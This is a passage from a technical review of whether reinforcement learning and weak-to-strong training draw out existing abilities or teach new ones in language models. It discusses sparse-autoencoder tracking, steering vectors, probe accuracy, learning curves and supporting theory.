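Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do on the sequential questions. They define expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts, but 64 failures cannot establish that the base model could never solve a problem. If it fails a question 64 times, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still about 4.6%. Three gains can also appear without any net improvement, as they did in the mathematics control.

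Six changes would split five to one or more unevenly by chance about 22% of the time. Both kinds of search question together show ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Training therefore probably raised coverage at 64 attempts, but only slightly.

Zhai and colleagues analysed how the agent changed and concluded that training reweighted its existing strategies, favouring those that more often led to correct answers. The base model and the trained model both stopped benefiting from extra rounds of search after the second, so training had not taught the agent to use longer chains of searches. The trained agent's searches were fairly probable under the base model, with a perplexity of 2.07, while its reasoning about the results was less probable, at 3.08.

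Supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same 200 questions lowered coverage on the sequential questions from 77 to 73. Over 64 attempts per question, the fine-tuned agent averaged about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the agent trained with reinforcement learning. In Wu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, supervised fine-tuning preserved coverage better than reinforcement learning did. The training data may explain the difference, since Wu and colleagues used a large and varied set of solutions, while Zhai and colleagues used 200 built to a fixed pattern.

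## Evidence from inside the model after reinforcement learning

Fixed-SAE Track, a method published in September 2026, looks for changes in a model's activations, whereas counting solutions shows only how often the model succeeds. The method's developers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions, on mathematics problems, and compared its internal features before, during and after training.

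The researchers concluded that training mainly elicited existing abilities. It mostly strengthened features connected with layout and answer format, and adding those features to the base model recovered about 80% of the gain. But some of their other results don't fit with elicitation alone. After longer training, the model also got more answers right regardless of format, and the features it needed for arithmetic did little when added to the base model.

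### One dictionary for every checkpoint

At each token, this model represents its current state as a list of 1,536 numbers. The numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, because a model often has more features than numbers to hold them, so each number contributes to many features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the first step:

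c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here *x* is the original list, *c* is the longer one, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. A second matrix rebuilds *x* from *c*. Each column of that matrix is a direction in the model's activations, and the corresponding entry of *c* measures how active that direction is. Because the network can use only a few directions at a time, many of them come to match something recognisable, such as a line break. The full set of directions, or features, is called a dictionary. The dictionary in this experiment had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once.

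If researchers trained a new dictionary for each checkpoint, feature 500 in one would have no fixed relation to feature 500 in the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes this problem in a study of how a small language model changed during pretraining. The study's 32 separate dictionaries had no common numbering, and a dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Fixed-SAE Track therefore trains one dictionary on pooled activations from the base model and all later checkpoints and freezes it. Each feature keeps the same direction throughout, so the researchers can follow how its activity changes. A new feature would show up as a direction that the base model hardly uses and later checkpoints use often.

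### Small changes near the output

The changes over 600 training steps were small, gradual and largest near the output. On the researchers' scale, the biggest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 and 0.060 at layer 27, in a model with 28 layers. The features that grew most responded to paragraph breaks, newlines and the boundaries between reasoning steps. About 86% of the total growth came in the first 50 steps. Similar features grew most in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

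This pattern fits elicitation, but the location of the changes is weak evidence for it. The last layers determine the next token, so any change in what the model writes has to appear there, wherever it began. A small early change can also grow as it passes through the network. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single constant vector at one layer of a model without changing the model's weights. Vectors at many layers, including early ones, produced similar gains in accuracy.

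### Right answers in the wrong format

The training reward required a correct answer inside a specified wrapper, either a pair of answer tags or a box, and the researchers' strict score requires the same. Their lenient score counts a correct answer in any format, and their tag rate is the share of responses with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer is right. On one word problem about DVDs, the base model worked out the correct answer, 7, but left off the wrapper, so it failed under strict scoring. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the wrapper.

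To test for elicitation, the researchers took the features that training had strengthened and added their directions to the base model's activations at several strengths.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base, steered at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Base, steered at strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

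At the best strength, steering raised strict accuracy by 14.2 points, slightly more than the 12.5 points from training. Steering therefore recovered the whole strict gain in this test, while the researchers' summary reports 80%. Both recovery figures mostly reflect answer format. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate, and this product is 2.5% for the base model. Raising only the tag rate to the trained model's level would increase the product to 14.7%, while raising only lenient accuracy would increase it to 2.8%.

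The confidence intervals match a test of 120 problems, which means that under lenient scoring the base model got 33 right, the trained model 37 and the steered model 40. Differences this small could easily be chance. The experiment shows that steering can make the base model use the required format, but not whether it can recover improvements in reasoning, because this training run produced little or no improvement.

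In an earlier analysis, the researchers used only lenient scoring and steered too strongly, which misled them into concluding that adding these features was useless or harmful. They dropped that conclusion after testing weaker steering and adding the strict score.

In other training runs, strict accuracy also rose more than lenient accuracy. Training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, raised strict accuracy on those problems by 23 points and lenient accuracy by 5. On the harder MATH-500 benchmark, the same model gained 13 points under strict scoring and 3 under lenient.

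Scoring can change a base model's apparent ability even more than this. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, accepted only boxed answers and measured Qwen2.5-1.5B at 0.63% on GSM8K. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, graded answers with a language model and measured the same model at 51.9%. The prompts and sampling settings also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. But a model that starts at 0.63% can improve a lot just by learning to box its answers.

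### Solutions the base model could already reach

The Fixed-SAE Track researchers also checked the 29 GSM8K problems that training had fixed. The base model solved every one of them at least once in 64 samples. This is a small coverage test of the kind used in the mathematics dispute, and it supports elicitation. The result suggests that the base model can probably solve more than 90% of such problems within 64 samples.

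Another test used a prompt with a few worked examples, which can show a model what kind of answer to give without changing its weights.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Trained, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On GSM8K, the examples alone produced about 97% of the gain from training, which is strong evidence that most of this gain was elicitation. On MATH-500, they produced only about 36%. The remaining 64% can't be counted as new learning, because the same examples lowered the trained model's score to 45.0%, almost exactly the base model's score. The examples may have limited both models on the harder problems, and a better prompt might have raised the base model's score further.

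### Gains from longer training

The researchers traced the plateau in the 600-step run to their training schedule, which had gradually reduced the size of the updates. When they resumed training for 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, the model started improving again, so the plateau did not show that there was little left to elicit.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
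|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Roughly two thirds of the gain in strict accuracy still came from formatting. If lenient accuracy had stayed at 30.0%, the higher tag rate alone would have raised strict accuracy to about 29.5%. The rest of the gain came from more correct answers, which the researchers describe as a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning.

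The improvement is also uncertain. These percentages are consistent with another test of 120 problems, which would mean the longer training added about 13 correct answers. Two independent samples of that size would differ by this much by chance about 8% of the time, although comparing the models problem by problem would be more precise.

Even a real rise in lenient accuracy could come from reweighting alone. To check, researchers would need to sample the base model many times on the problems that the trained model began to solve during the longer run.

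The lenient gain also depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics but not on following instructions, gained 10 to 15 points, while the instruction-tuned version gained very little. Both explanations predict this, because earlier tuning could already have elicited the ability or taught it.

### Arithmetic features that steering could not supply

The researchers next looked for features that the model uses to reason. They selected features that were highly active in the base model's rare correct solutions, responded more to hard mathematics than to trivial problems, became stronger on several benchmarks after training, and were prominent late in a solution.

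Removing these features from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing format features changed accuracy by less than one point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. The drop was mostly limited to arithmetic, since scores on tests of general knowledge and logic barely moved. In one example, the model still produced orderly steps but got the numbers wrong.

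Adding the same features' directions to the base model did not reproduce the effect of training. Holding the features at a chosen level worked better, but even the best setting raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning.

Despite this failure, the base model already had these features. The researchers had selected them partly because they were active in the base model's own correct solutions. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. The researchers conclude that arithmetic depends on a process the model has to sustain, which a fixed direction can't replace.

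That is plausible, since a fixed direction is the same for every calculation, whatever the numbers. Training may have taught the model to sustain the process or made it do so more reliably. The second explanation is better supported, because the base model's occasional correct solutions show that it could already sometimes sustain the process for long enough.

The failure may also be partly because of where and how the researchers added the features. Their main dictionary covers layer 27, and a direction added there passes through almost no later layers. It can directly make a newline or an answer tag more likely, but it can hardly affect the calculation that produces the next token. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it worked mainly by changing the first word of the response. Starting each response with "To" produced about three quarters of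 the vector's gain.

The way researchers choose a direction can matter just as much. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied image generators trained with reinforcement learning. For a model trained to draw legible text, they added the average change in its activations to the base model and recovered 21.5% of the gain. When they instead fitted constant vectors to make the base model's output match the trained model's, they recovered 94.4%. If they had tried only the average, they might have concluded that no constant vector could reproduce the gain.

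### Changes a dictionary can miss

Throughout training, the shared dictionary failed to explain about 52% of the variation in the activations it covers, so a new feature could be in the part it doesn't reconstruct. Even a perfect dictionary could miss a change in computation, because training might alter which features trigger which others, or how long they stay active, without creating a new direction. Venhoff and colleagues similarly think feature-by-feature comparisons are poorly suited to finding a rule that coordinates many steps of reasoning.

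Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial data with known features, and found that one type of sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the data better without finding the true features. Fixed-SAE Track uses its own synthetic benchmark, also with known features, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new ones. Such a benchmark can test whether the method would detect a new feature, but not whether one appeared during mathematics training. It also doesn't cover new ways of combining old features.

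Most of the causal evidence comes from models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Removing features from the 3B and 7B models gave inconclusive results.

### Steering with help from the trained model

Venhoff and colleagues tested steering on base models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step. For each category, they then fitted a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.

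The base model writes a solution while the trained model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the researchers use the trained model's activations to determine the category and add the matching vector to the base model. A small network sets the vector's strength. The table shows how much of the gap between the base and trained models this method closed for three trained models, all built on Qwen2.5-32B.

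| Trained model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | About 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | About 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Distillation-style training, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% | 23–29% |

Steering recovered about 76% of the gap across three benchmarks for four models trained only with reinforcement learning. For four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches the average for GSM8K and MATH500, but the average across all three benchmarks is about 8%. They infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps themselves.

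Since a language model graded the answers, a missing box or tag matters less here than in the Fixed-SAE Track experiment. But the steered base model still relies on the trained model, which determines when to steer and which vector to use. The vectors were also fitted to predict the trained model's next tokens. When the researchers chose categories at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. With random timing, it fell to 28% for the 32B model and below zero for the 1.5B model.

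So the base model can carry out many of the steps, but much of the benefit depends on the trained model choosing which step to use. Whether the gain counts as elicitation depends on whether choosing the right step is part of the ability. Recovery is lower for distilled models, which Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge could reflect either new reasoning steps or a failure to find good enough vectors.

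*What RL Brings to Reasoning* shows how much such choices can matter on AIME problems. The researchers had the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, write solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

Simpler interventions recovered less. Starting every solution with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Keeping that opening and using the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement gave 14.7%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit. Most of the gain on these problems depended on what the trained model wrote at the points of disagreement, so knowing where to intervene was not enough.

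### Does successful steering prove elicitation?

In their study of bias-only adaptation, Sinii and colleagues added one constant vector to each layer of the base model and trained only these vectors with reinforcement learning, without using a trained model as a guide. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 73.8% on GSM8K this way, compared with 78.9% when they trained the whole model. They take this as evidence that the base model already had the reasoning ability, on the working assumption that steering vectors like these can amplify existing features but can't create new ones.

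Meral and colleagues tested steering on image models where they knew the training had taught something new. They invented six people, generated ten pictures of each and fine-tuned an image model to draw them. They then fitted constant vectors to make the original model imitate the fine-tuned one.

| What fine-tuning had changed | Share of the gain recovered by constant vectors |
|---|---|
| Six image models after reinforcement learning | 90–96% |
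| Ability to draw six invented people | 68–83% |

Constant vectors recovered most of the improvement in likeness, even though the original model had not been trained on images of these people. The model could already draw faces, so it didn't need to learn everything about them. But it still had to learn the details of each new face, and the fitted vectors could store some of them. Images made with the vectors often roughly resembled the person but had the wrong identity. A small weight update with the same number of parameters recovered 81–91% of the improvement and kept more detail.

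Recovery was still lower for the invented people than for the models trained with reinforcement learning, so steering may help distinguish elicitation from new learning when researchers have a control like this one. Without a control, a high recovery percentage is not enough to tell them apart. Fixed-SAE Track reports 80% recovery from its own steering, which would fall within the range for people the image model had never seen, although language models may behave differently from image models.

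## Probe accuracy and learning curves in weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues (2023) attributed a student's lead over its supervisor to knowledge the student already had, but their measurements only partly support this. Simple classifiers attached to the unchanged student showed the same broad trends as full fine-tuning, which suggests that the information was there from the start. Yet fine-tuning on the supervisor's flawed labels made the right answers easier to read from the student's activations, raising a probe's accuracy from 72% to 78%. The student's own answers often improved early in training and then got worse.

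### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, with the largest trained on about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of each answer so that guessing would score 50%. They also had models find the best first move in chess puzzles and predict which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred.

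| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Preferred replies | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little |

These figures compare the student with its supervisor, not with the student before fine-tuning. In chess, the student could already play before fine-tuning because its pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Some students with much weaker supervisors played worse after fine-tuning than before. For example, a supervisor might solve 20% of puzzles, the untrained student 40%, the trained student 35% and the strong ceiling 60%. The student would then have recovered 37.5% of the gap between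 supervisor and ceiling, even though training lowered its accuracy by five percentage points.

On the language questions, a change to the training objective helped a great deal. Besides matching the supervisor's label, the student also had to match its own current prediction, rounded to a firm yes or no:

(1 − α) · CE(student, supervisor's label) + α · CE(student, student's rounded prediction)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between predictions and labels. α rose to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The extra term gives the student no outside information about any particular question, so the result fits elicitation. The researchers did use one outside fact, the known balance of answers, when they set the cut-off so that half of each batch counted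 as yes. This made little difference for most datasets but helped significantly on a few.

Results from prompting also support elicitation. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, and for the largest models this was competitive with fine-tuning on many of those tasks. The researchers caution that pretraining may have included similar questions, which would make this knowledge unusually easy to elicit.

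Later work has found weak-to-strong gains outside the GPT-4 family, in openly available models. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, saw consistent gains on 21 language datasets with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between Qwen1.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed these researchers on the same problem. However, we can't tell from a recovery figure alone where the student's extra accuracy came from.

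### Probes before and after training on weak labels

To test how accurate the student could be without changing its representations, Burns and colleagues froze both models' weights and trained only a new linear classifier on each. The supervisor's classifier was trained on correct labels, and the student's on the supervisor's labels. Full fine-tuning gave better accuracy, but the trends were similar, and the frozen student could still be more accurate than its supervisor. The classifier could only combine information already in the student's activations, so at least some of the gain did not depend on new representations.

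In another experiment, they measured whether fine-tuning on weak labels changed how accurate a probe was. They trained probes on the final activations, just before the layer that produces the model's output, and averaged the results over a subset of the language tasks.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
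| Full fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels closed 60% of the accuracy gap between the base-model probe and full fine-tuning on correct labels. Burns and colleagues conclude that the training made the correct concept "more linear", even though many of the training labels were wrong.

The rise in probe accuracy shows that training changed the representation, but not that it added knowledge. A linear probe adds up weighted activations, so it can miss information that the model stores in another form. Suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of two facts is true, and each fact has its own activation. If all four combinations are equally common, no linear probe on those two activations can get more than 75% right. Once the model also computes whether the facts differ, a probe can reach 100%, even though the two activations already held all the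 information needed. Training can also make information that only earlier layers held available in the final layer.

The student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe, which reached 78% accuracy. The student's activations therefore contained information about the right answers that its output did not reflect. Burns and colleagues compare this with earlier work on models trained with biased labels, whose outputs were biased even though their activations still represented the intended concept well. They suggest fine-tuning on weak labels and then using a probe to extract the concept. In EleutherAI's tests on open models, several probe-based changes to weak-to-strong training generally failed to help.

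Fine-tuning can improve a model's answers while leaving probe accuracy almost unchanged. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports an example from outside weak-to-strong training, using Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that processes images and text. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate at answering questions about diagrams, but probes recovered information about the diagrams about as well as before. This was true whether the training covered only the language model or the vision part as well. The paper's preferred explanation is that training made existing information usable, but it also raises the possibility that the probes missed a change in non-linear processing or in later stages of producing an answer.

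Training on weak labels also changes the activations of newer language models. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained Llama-8B to predict human preferences from a weaker model's labels and measured how far its activations moved from those of the base model. Most of the movement was in the middle and final layers. Penalising movement generally helped, but the model that moved least was not the best, because a very strong penalty kept the student from adapting to the task. These measurements don't show whether correct answers became easier to read from the activations.

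### What a probe can get wrong

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn a task that the base model had not learned. In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, DINO's activations made the classes easy to learn, but the classifier learned their names from 40,000 labelled images. Researchers can estimate the probe's own contribution by training the same probe on a model with random weights, or by reducing the number of labelled examples, since a probe that needs only a few has less opportunity to learn the task.

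This problem is less serious for the comparison between 72% and 78%. Both probes learned from correct labels, so their ability to learn the task does not by itself explain the difference. But the second model had extra training on the task, and most of its weak labels were probably right, so the rise could come from knowledge in those labels as well as from better access to existing knowledge. A useful control would be to fine-tune the student on weak labels for a different task and then probe it on this one. If accuracy rose just as much, the rise could not be due to information about this task in the weak labels.

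A probe may also find information that the model never uses. If people usually prefer longer replies, a probe that reads length will predict their preferences better than chance, even if the model ignores length when it judges a reply. High probe accuracy shows only that the information is available. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the model's behavior changes. Fixed-SAE Track removed arithmetic features, and the model's accuracy fell.

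Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used probes to study how the ability to learn from weak labels develops during pretraining. (They are a different group from the Yao and colleagues who proposed two stages of reinforcement learning.) They tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with one-billion-parameter models from the same families as supervisors. The students' task was to predict which replies people had judged more helpful or more harmless. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to learn well from the weak labels. Performance then improved and eventually levelled off.

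Over the first 50 checkpoints, the students did better when a linear probe was more accurate on the task. The table compares the probe with evaluation loss, a general measure of how well a model predicts text. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit explains.

| Model and task | R² for probe accuracy | R² for evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
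| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Yao and colleagues call the probe substantially more predictive than evaluation loss, which is true in three of the four cases. But they describe their students as linear classifiers on a frozen model, so the probe and the student both look for a linear pattern in the same activations and differ mainly in whose labels they learn from. Both also improve as pretraining continues, which would produce a correlation even if neither depended on the other. The study supports the claim that pretraining supplies useful features, but it does not test whether weak labels make those features easier to read.

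### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Learning curves show how accuracy changes during training, which a single probe reading cannot. On the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first, then lost accuracy well before the end of their first pass through the data. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout. There were also declines on the language tasks.

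If Burns and colleagues had stopped each run at its best point on the test set, the students would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. These figures may be slightly too high, since choosing the best of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. People also couldn't use this method without correct labels. Stopping instead when the student best matched held-out weak labels lost about 10 of the 15 points on the language tasks.

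The early rise matches what the learning-curve diagnostic predicts for elicitation. The later decline seems to come from the student learning general patterns in the supervisor's mistakes. It is not ordinary memorisation, because on the preference task it began before the student had seen any example twice. If the student could not predict those mistakes before training, the decline reflects new, though unwanted, learning. The same run can thus begin with elicitation and continue with new learning.

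Agreement between the two models supports this account. In plain fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right, which is possible only if they copied some of its mistakes. For tasks with two possible answers, there is an exact relationship. If the supervisor's accuracy is *a* and the student copies a fraction *w* of its mistakes, then

student accuracy − agreement = (1 − a)(1 − 2w)

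The student's accuracy exceeds its agreement with the supervisor only when it copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. In a made-up example, the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the strong ceiling is 90%.

| Stage of training | Supervisor's right answers copied | Supervisor's mistakes copied | Agreement | Student accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 84.5% | 72.5% |
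| Late | 98% | 80% | 92.6% | 74.6% | 23% |
| Complete imitation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |

A student can therefore beat its supervisor while copying most of the supervisor's mistakes, as in the second row. With the added confidence term, a few of the most successful students in the 2023 experiments agreed with their supervisor less often than they answered correctly, so those on the two-choice tasks must have copied fewer than half of its mistakes.

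Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's mistakes may be hard for a pretrained model to learn, at least from limited data. They warn that this may not hold when people supervise a very capable model, since its pretraining would have taught it a lot about how people judge things, including the mistakes they make.

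### The supervisor's mistakes affect the curve

The shape of a learning curve depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels as well as on what the student knows. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. Students trained on a real supervisor's labels often improved and then began to copy its mistakes. Students began copying mistakes much sooner when the labels were wrong on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to spot. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. The students started with the same knowledge in every case, so the timing of a peak cannot directly measure that knowledge.

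They also made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding its answer to each question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. The added sentence gave the student an easier way to match the labels without removing any of its knowledge of the tasks, so a student's failure to beat its supervisor is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

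A student's success can also be ambiguous. In a further test, the researchers trained linear classifiers on one model's activations for science questions. The student gained little when it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, but it was much more accurate than the labels when the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones. Random errors have no pattern to learn and tend to cancel out over many examples, so a student with enough data could outperform such labels even if it had known nothing about the task beforehand.

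Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula for this effect in a simple case. The student is a linear model with fixed features, and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that its features can represent and filters out the rest. It also has a minimum error of its own, because its features may not be able to represent the truth exactly. Its improvement over the supervisor is

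error filtered out − the student's minimum error

In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if the minimum error is 2 and the supervisor error has parts of size 4 and 1. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the smaller part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6. Li and Cai also prove that even an unlimited amount of unlabelled data may not be enough on its own to determine which situation applies.

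### An early peak without prior knowledge

A student can show an early peak and a later decline even without pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a small neural network that starts from random weights and learns from a simpler supervisor network. The artificial examples contain easy clues, hard clues or both. In a picture of a dog, for instance, the face might be an easy clue and the tail a hard one. The supervisor can learn only the easy clues, so it can do no better than guess on examples that contain only hard ones.

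The supervisor usually labels the mixed examples correctly because of their easy clues. The student can learn the hard clues from these examples and then use them where the supervisor was guessing. Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student can reach almost perfect test accuracy while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. In their experiments, training until the student matched every label brought its accuracy back to about the supervisor's level. The student had no earlier knowledge of the task to draw on.

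Yao and colleagues' theory gives the opposite result for a harder task, in which the target has no linear or quadratic pattern that a model could pick up at the start. A randomly initialised student fails to learn this task from an amount of data proportional to the input size, even with correct labels, but a student that starts close enough to the right solution can learn it from weak labels. In simulations with a good starting point, the student's error fell quickly below the supervisor's, then slowly rose back towards it.

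An early peak is good evidence of elicitation only if the student could not have learned the task from scratch in the same time. A direct test for the GPT-4 experiments would be to train a randomly initialised copy of the student on the same labels. The copy would probably fail on most of the language tasks, because they require the ability to read. But that failure would not show whether pretraining had taught the student the specific task or only the general skills needed to learn it quickly.

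### Which conflicts the researchers noticed

The main measurements by Burns and colleagues support different interpretations when each is taken alone.

| Measurement | Result | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers on frozen models | Similar trends to full fine-tuning | The information was already present |
| Probe before and after fine-tuning on weak labels | 72%, then 78% | Training changed the representation |
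| Start of the learning curve | Accuracy rises quickly | Elicitation |
| Rest of the curve, when the student is much larger | Accuracy falls as the student copies mistakes | New learning of the supervisor's errors |

The researchers discuss the conflict between drawing out the student's knowledge and teaching it the supervisor's mistakes, and they designed the confidence term to reduce it. They also note that probes after weak-label training do better than the student's own answers. In their view, a concept that becomes easier to read has become more "salient", meaning that the model already had it and training made it more prominent, so they do not treat the rise from 72% to 78% as evidence against elicitation. The rise poses a problem for this view only when it is set beside the frozen-model results and the usual rule for interpreting probes, which counts whatever a probe can read before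 training as existing knowledge. By that rule, the extra six points need another explanation.

Fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct concept easier for a probe to read from the student's activations, yet continued training on such labels often made the student's answers worse. Both could be true of the same model if its activations keep improving while its output layer learns to copy the supervisor. The published probe figures are averages for one stage of training, so they do not show what happened to the activations as the answers got worse. Probing the student at regular intervals, with correct labels, would help show this. If probe accuracy stayed high while the answers got worse, the student would still have the information but would not be using it in its answers. If probe accuracy fell too, learning the supervisor's mistakes would have damaged the representation itself.

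### A theory of feature elicitation

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) offers an explanation of how a student's representation can change during training even when the student already has some knowledge of the concept. In this theory, pretraining gives the student the concept's approximate location, and the weak labels help it find the exact one.

They describe each input as a list of *d* numbers, *x*, and the correct score as a sum over several tasks:

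r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + …

Each task depends on the input only through one direction, θ. The student does not know the direction for the task it is about to learn, but it does know a smaller space of *s* dimensions that contains it. It generates inputs that lie mostly in this space, asks the supervisor to score them, and updates its neurons using a transformed version of the scores. Early in training, the overlap *z* between a suitable neuron and the right direction grows by a roughly constant percentage at each step:

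next z ≈ (1 + ηc) · z

Here η is the learning rate and *c* is a constant. The number of steps needed depends on *s*, not on the much larger *d*.

In the simulation, *d* was 1,024 and *s* was 128. A random direction in the full space typically overlaps with the right one by about 0.03, compared with about 0.09 in the smaller space. Neurons that started with the right signs and enough overlap reached an overlap of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. Neurons for a related task kept almost all of their original alignment.

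This fits the probe results well. The student begins with relevant information, so a probe on the base model can do better than chance. Training then aligns the student's neurons with the task, which should make the concept easier to read. The theory could also explain another result from 2023. Burns and colleagues first trained students to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without labels showing which replies people preferred. These students later recovered about 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap. Awano and Suzuki suggest that such training focuses the student on the relevant part of its knowledge.

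The theory does not explain why a student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the task itself. It assumes the supervisor has already found almost exactly the right direction, and the supervisor's own error limits the accuracy the theory guarantees for the student. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses the supervisor because it learns the new task while keeping other abilities that the supervisor lacks. Burns and colleagues instead measured whether the student beat the supervisor on the supervisor's own task.

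The theory also does not predict the later fall in accuracy. It proves that the student's other features survive a training run of a certain length, which Awano and Suzuki present as a reason for stopping early, but it does not describe what happens if training continues. It covers only the first layer of a two-layer network and assumes that the task gives the same score when the projection θ · x changes sign. The student in the theory also chooses its own inputs, whereas students in the 2023 experiments learned from a fixed set.

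In the simulation, a student fine-tuned directly on the correct scores had not learned the task after 20 million steps, and its neurons for the related task had drifted towards the new task. But this student received inputs spread over all 1,024 dimensions and did not use the transformed scores, so its failure does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students trained on correct labels generally did better than those trained on weak labels.

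Whether this process counts as elicitation depends on how much information the student must already have. Restricting the search to the right 128 of 1,024 dimensions makes it much easier, but a random direction within those 128 is still nearly unrelated to the task. The supervisor's labels supply the missing information. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines that contribution in real language models by testing whether students gain more when their supervisors' knowledge differs from their own.

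## Latent knowledge or the supervisor's knowledge in weak-to-strong gains

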